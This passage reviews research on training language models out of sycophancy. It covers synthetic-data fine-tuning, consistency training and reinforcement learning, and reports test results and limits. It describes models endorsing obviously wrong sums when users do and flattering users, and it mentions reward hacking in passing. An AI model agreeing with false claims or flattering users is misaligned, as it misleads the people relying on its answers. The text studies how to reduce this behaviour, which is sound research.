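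One test asked for opinions on questions in politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. After training, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The other test used 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, all the models tended to endorse these sums when the user did, though the larger ones rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion. After training, the larger models rejected nearly all of them even when the user endorsed them, although the added data contained no arithmetic.

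The smallest model got worse and endorsed every wrong sum. It may have been guessing about many of the claims, in which case the filter would have kept its lucky guesses. Filtering was also essential for a larger model, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. It was nearly perfect on the sums when the researchers removed every claim it had got wrong, but behaved erratically when they removed none.

The gains depended partly on format. They were largest on the language-research questions and the sums, whose prompts resemble the training template, and smaller on politics and philosophy, whose prompts differ more. Training beyond 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again. Every sum was wrong, so a model that had learned to contradict users would get a perfect score on them. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums, because the models could not reliably recognize them as true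 even without a user's opinion.

A later test suggests that the effect also depends on the model. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) applied the same kind of synthetic data to two Gemma 2 models, and their scores on the language-research questions differed by 49 points.

### Transfer to other kinds of sycophancy

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a related method on newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They recorded each model's answers to multiple-choice questions, then added a sentence to each question saying that the user prefers a wrong option. They trained the model to give its original answer to the altered question. This training needs no correct labels and can include questions that the model gets wrong.

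The training reduced sycophancy in every model tested without lowering MMLU accuracy. Training on answers from the older GPT-3.5 instead of the model's own did lower MMLU accuracy. The training questions came from other datasets, so the gain carried over to new subject matter. But in both training and testing, the pressure came from a user suggesting a wrong option, so a model could do well on both by avoiding whatever the user suggests.

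*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models which often adopted a user's position also tended to adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable, including when that source corrected their mistakes. Training against sycophancy may therefore also make models less likely to accept valid corrections. Many tests cannot distinguish this from better judgment. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes one popular benchmark for counting any change of answer after a rebuttal as sycophancy, even when the change is justified.

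A better test includes cases where the user is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly, with the user tentatively suggesting the correct answer. Models trained with the paper's reinforcement learning method accepted 65% to 80% of these corrections. For two of the three models, this was a higher rate than with any other method tested, so resisting wrong suggestions does not have to mean rejecting correct ones.

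*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that several methods for training models to answer more consistently reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing what was intended) but increased sycophancy, probably because the sycophantic answers were already consistent and the training reinforced them. Irpan and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the target answer from a prompt that contains no user opinion.

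Agreeing with false claims is only one kind of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that models represent agreement and excessive praise separately, and warns that a model may still flatter after it stops agreeing with false beliefs. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that flattery and group pressure act through different internal pathways, so training against one might not reduce the other.

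Broader transfer is possible, however. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained five models with a reward that scores resistance to pressure separately from other qualities. In training, the pressure came from an explicit statement of authority at the start of the prompt. Sycophancy also fell under other forms of pressure, such as doubt about the model's answer or the question "My doctor told me X, is she right?" Because this method changes the reward as well as the data, the result doesn't show that added examples alone would transfer as widely.

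Generated data can also pass on sycophancy without containing any. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that models trained with DPO on neutral answers from other models could pick up those models' tendency to agree with users. Filtering out sycophantic content would not prevent this, so developers also need to test the trained model for sycophancy.
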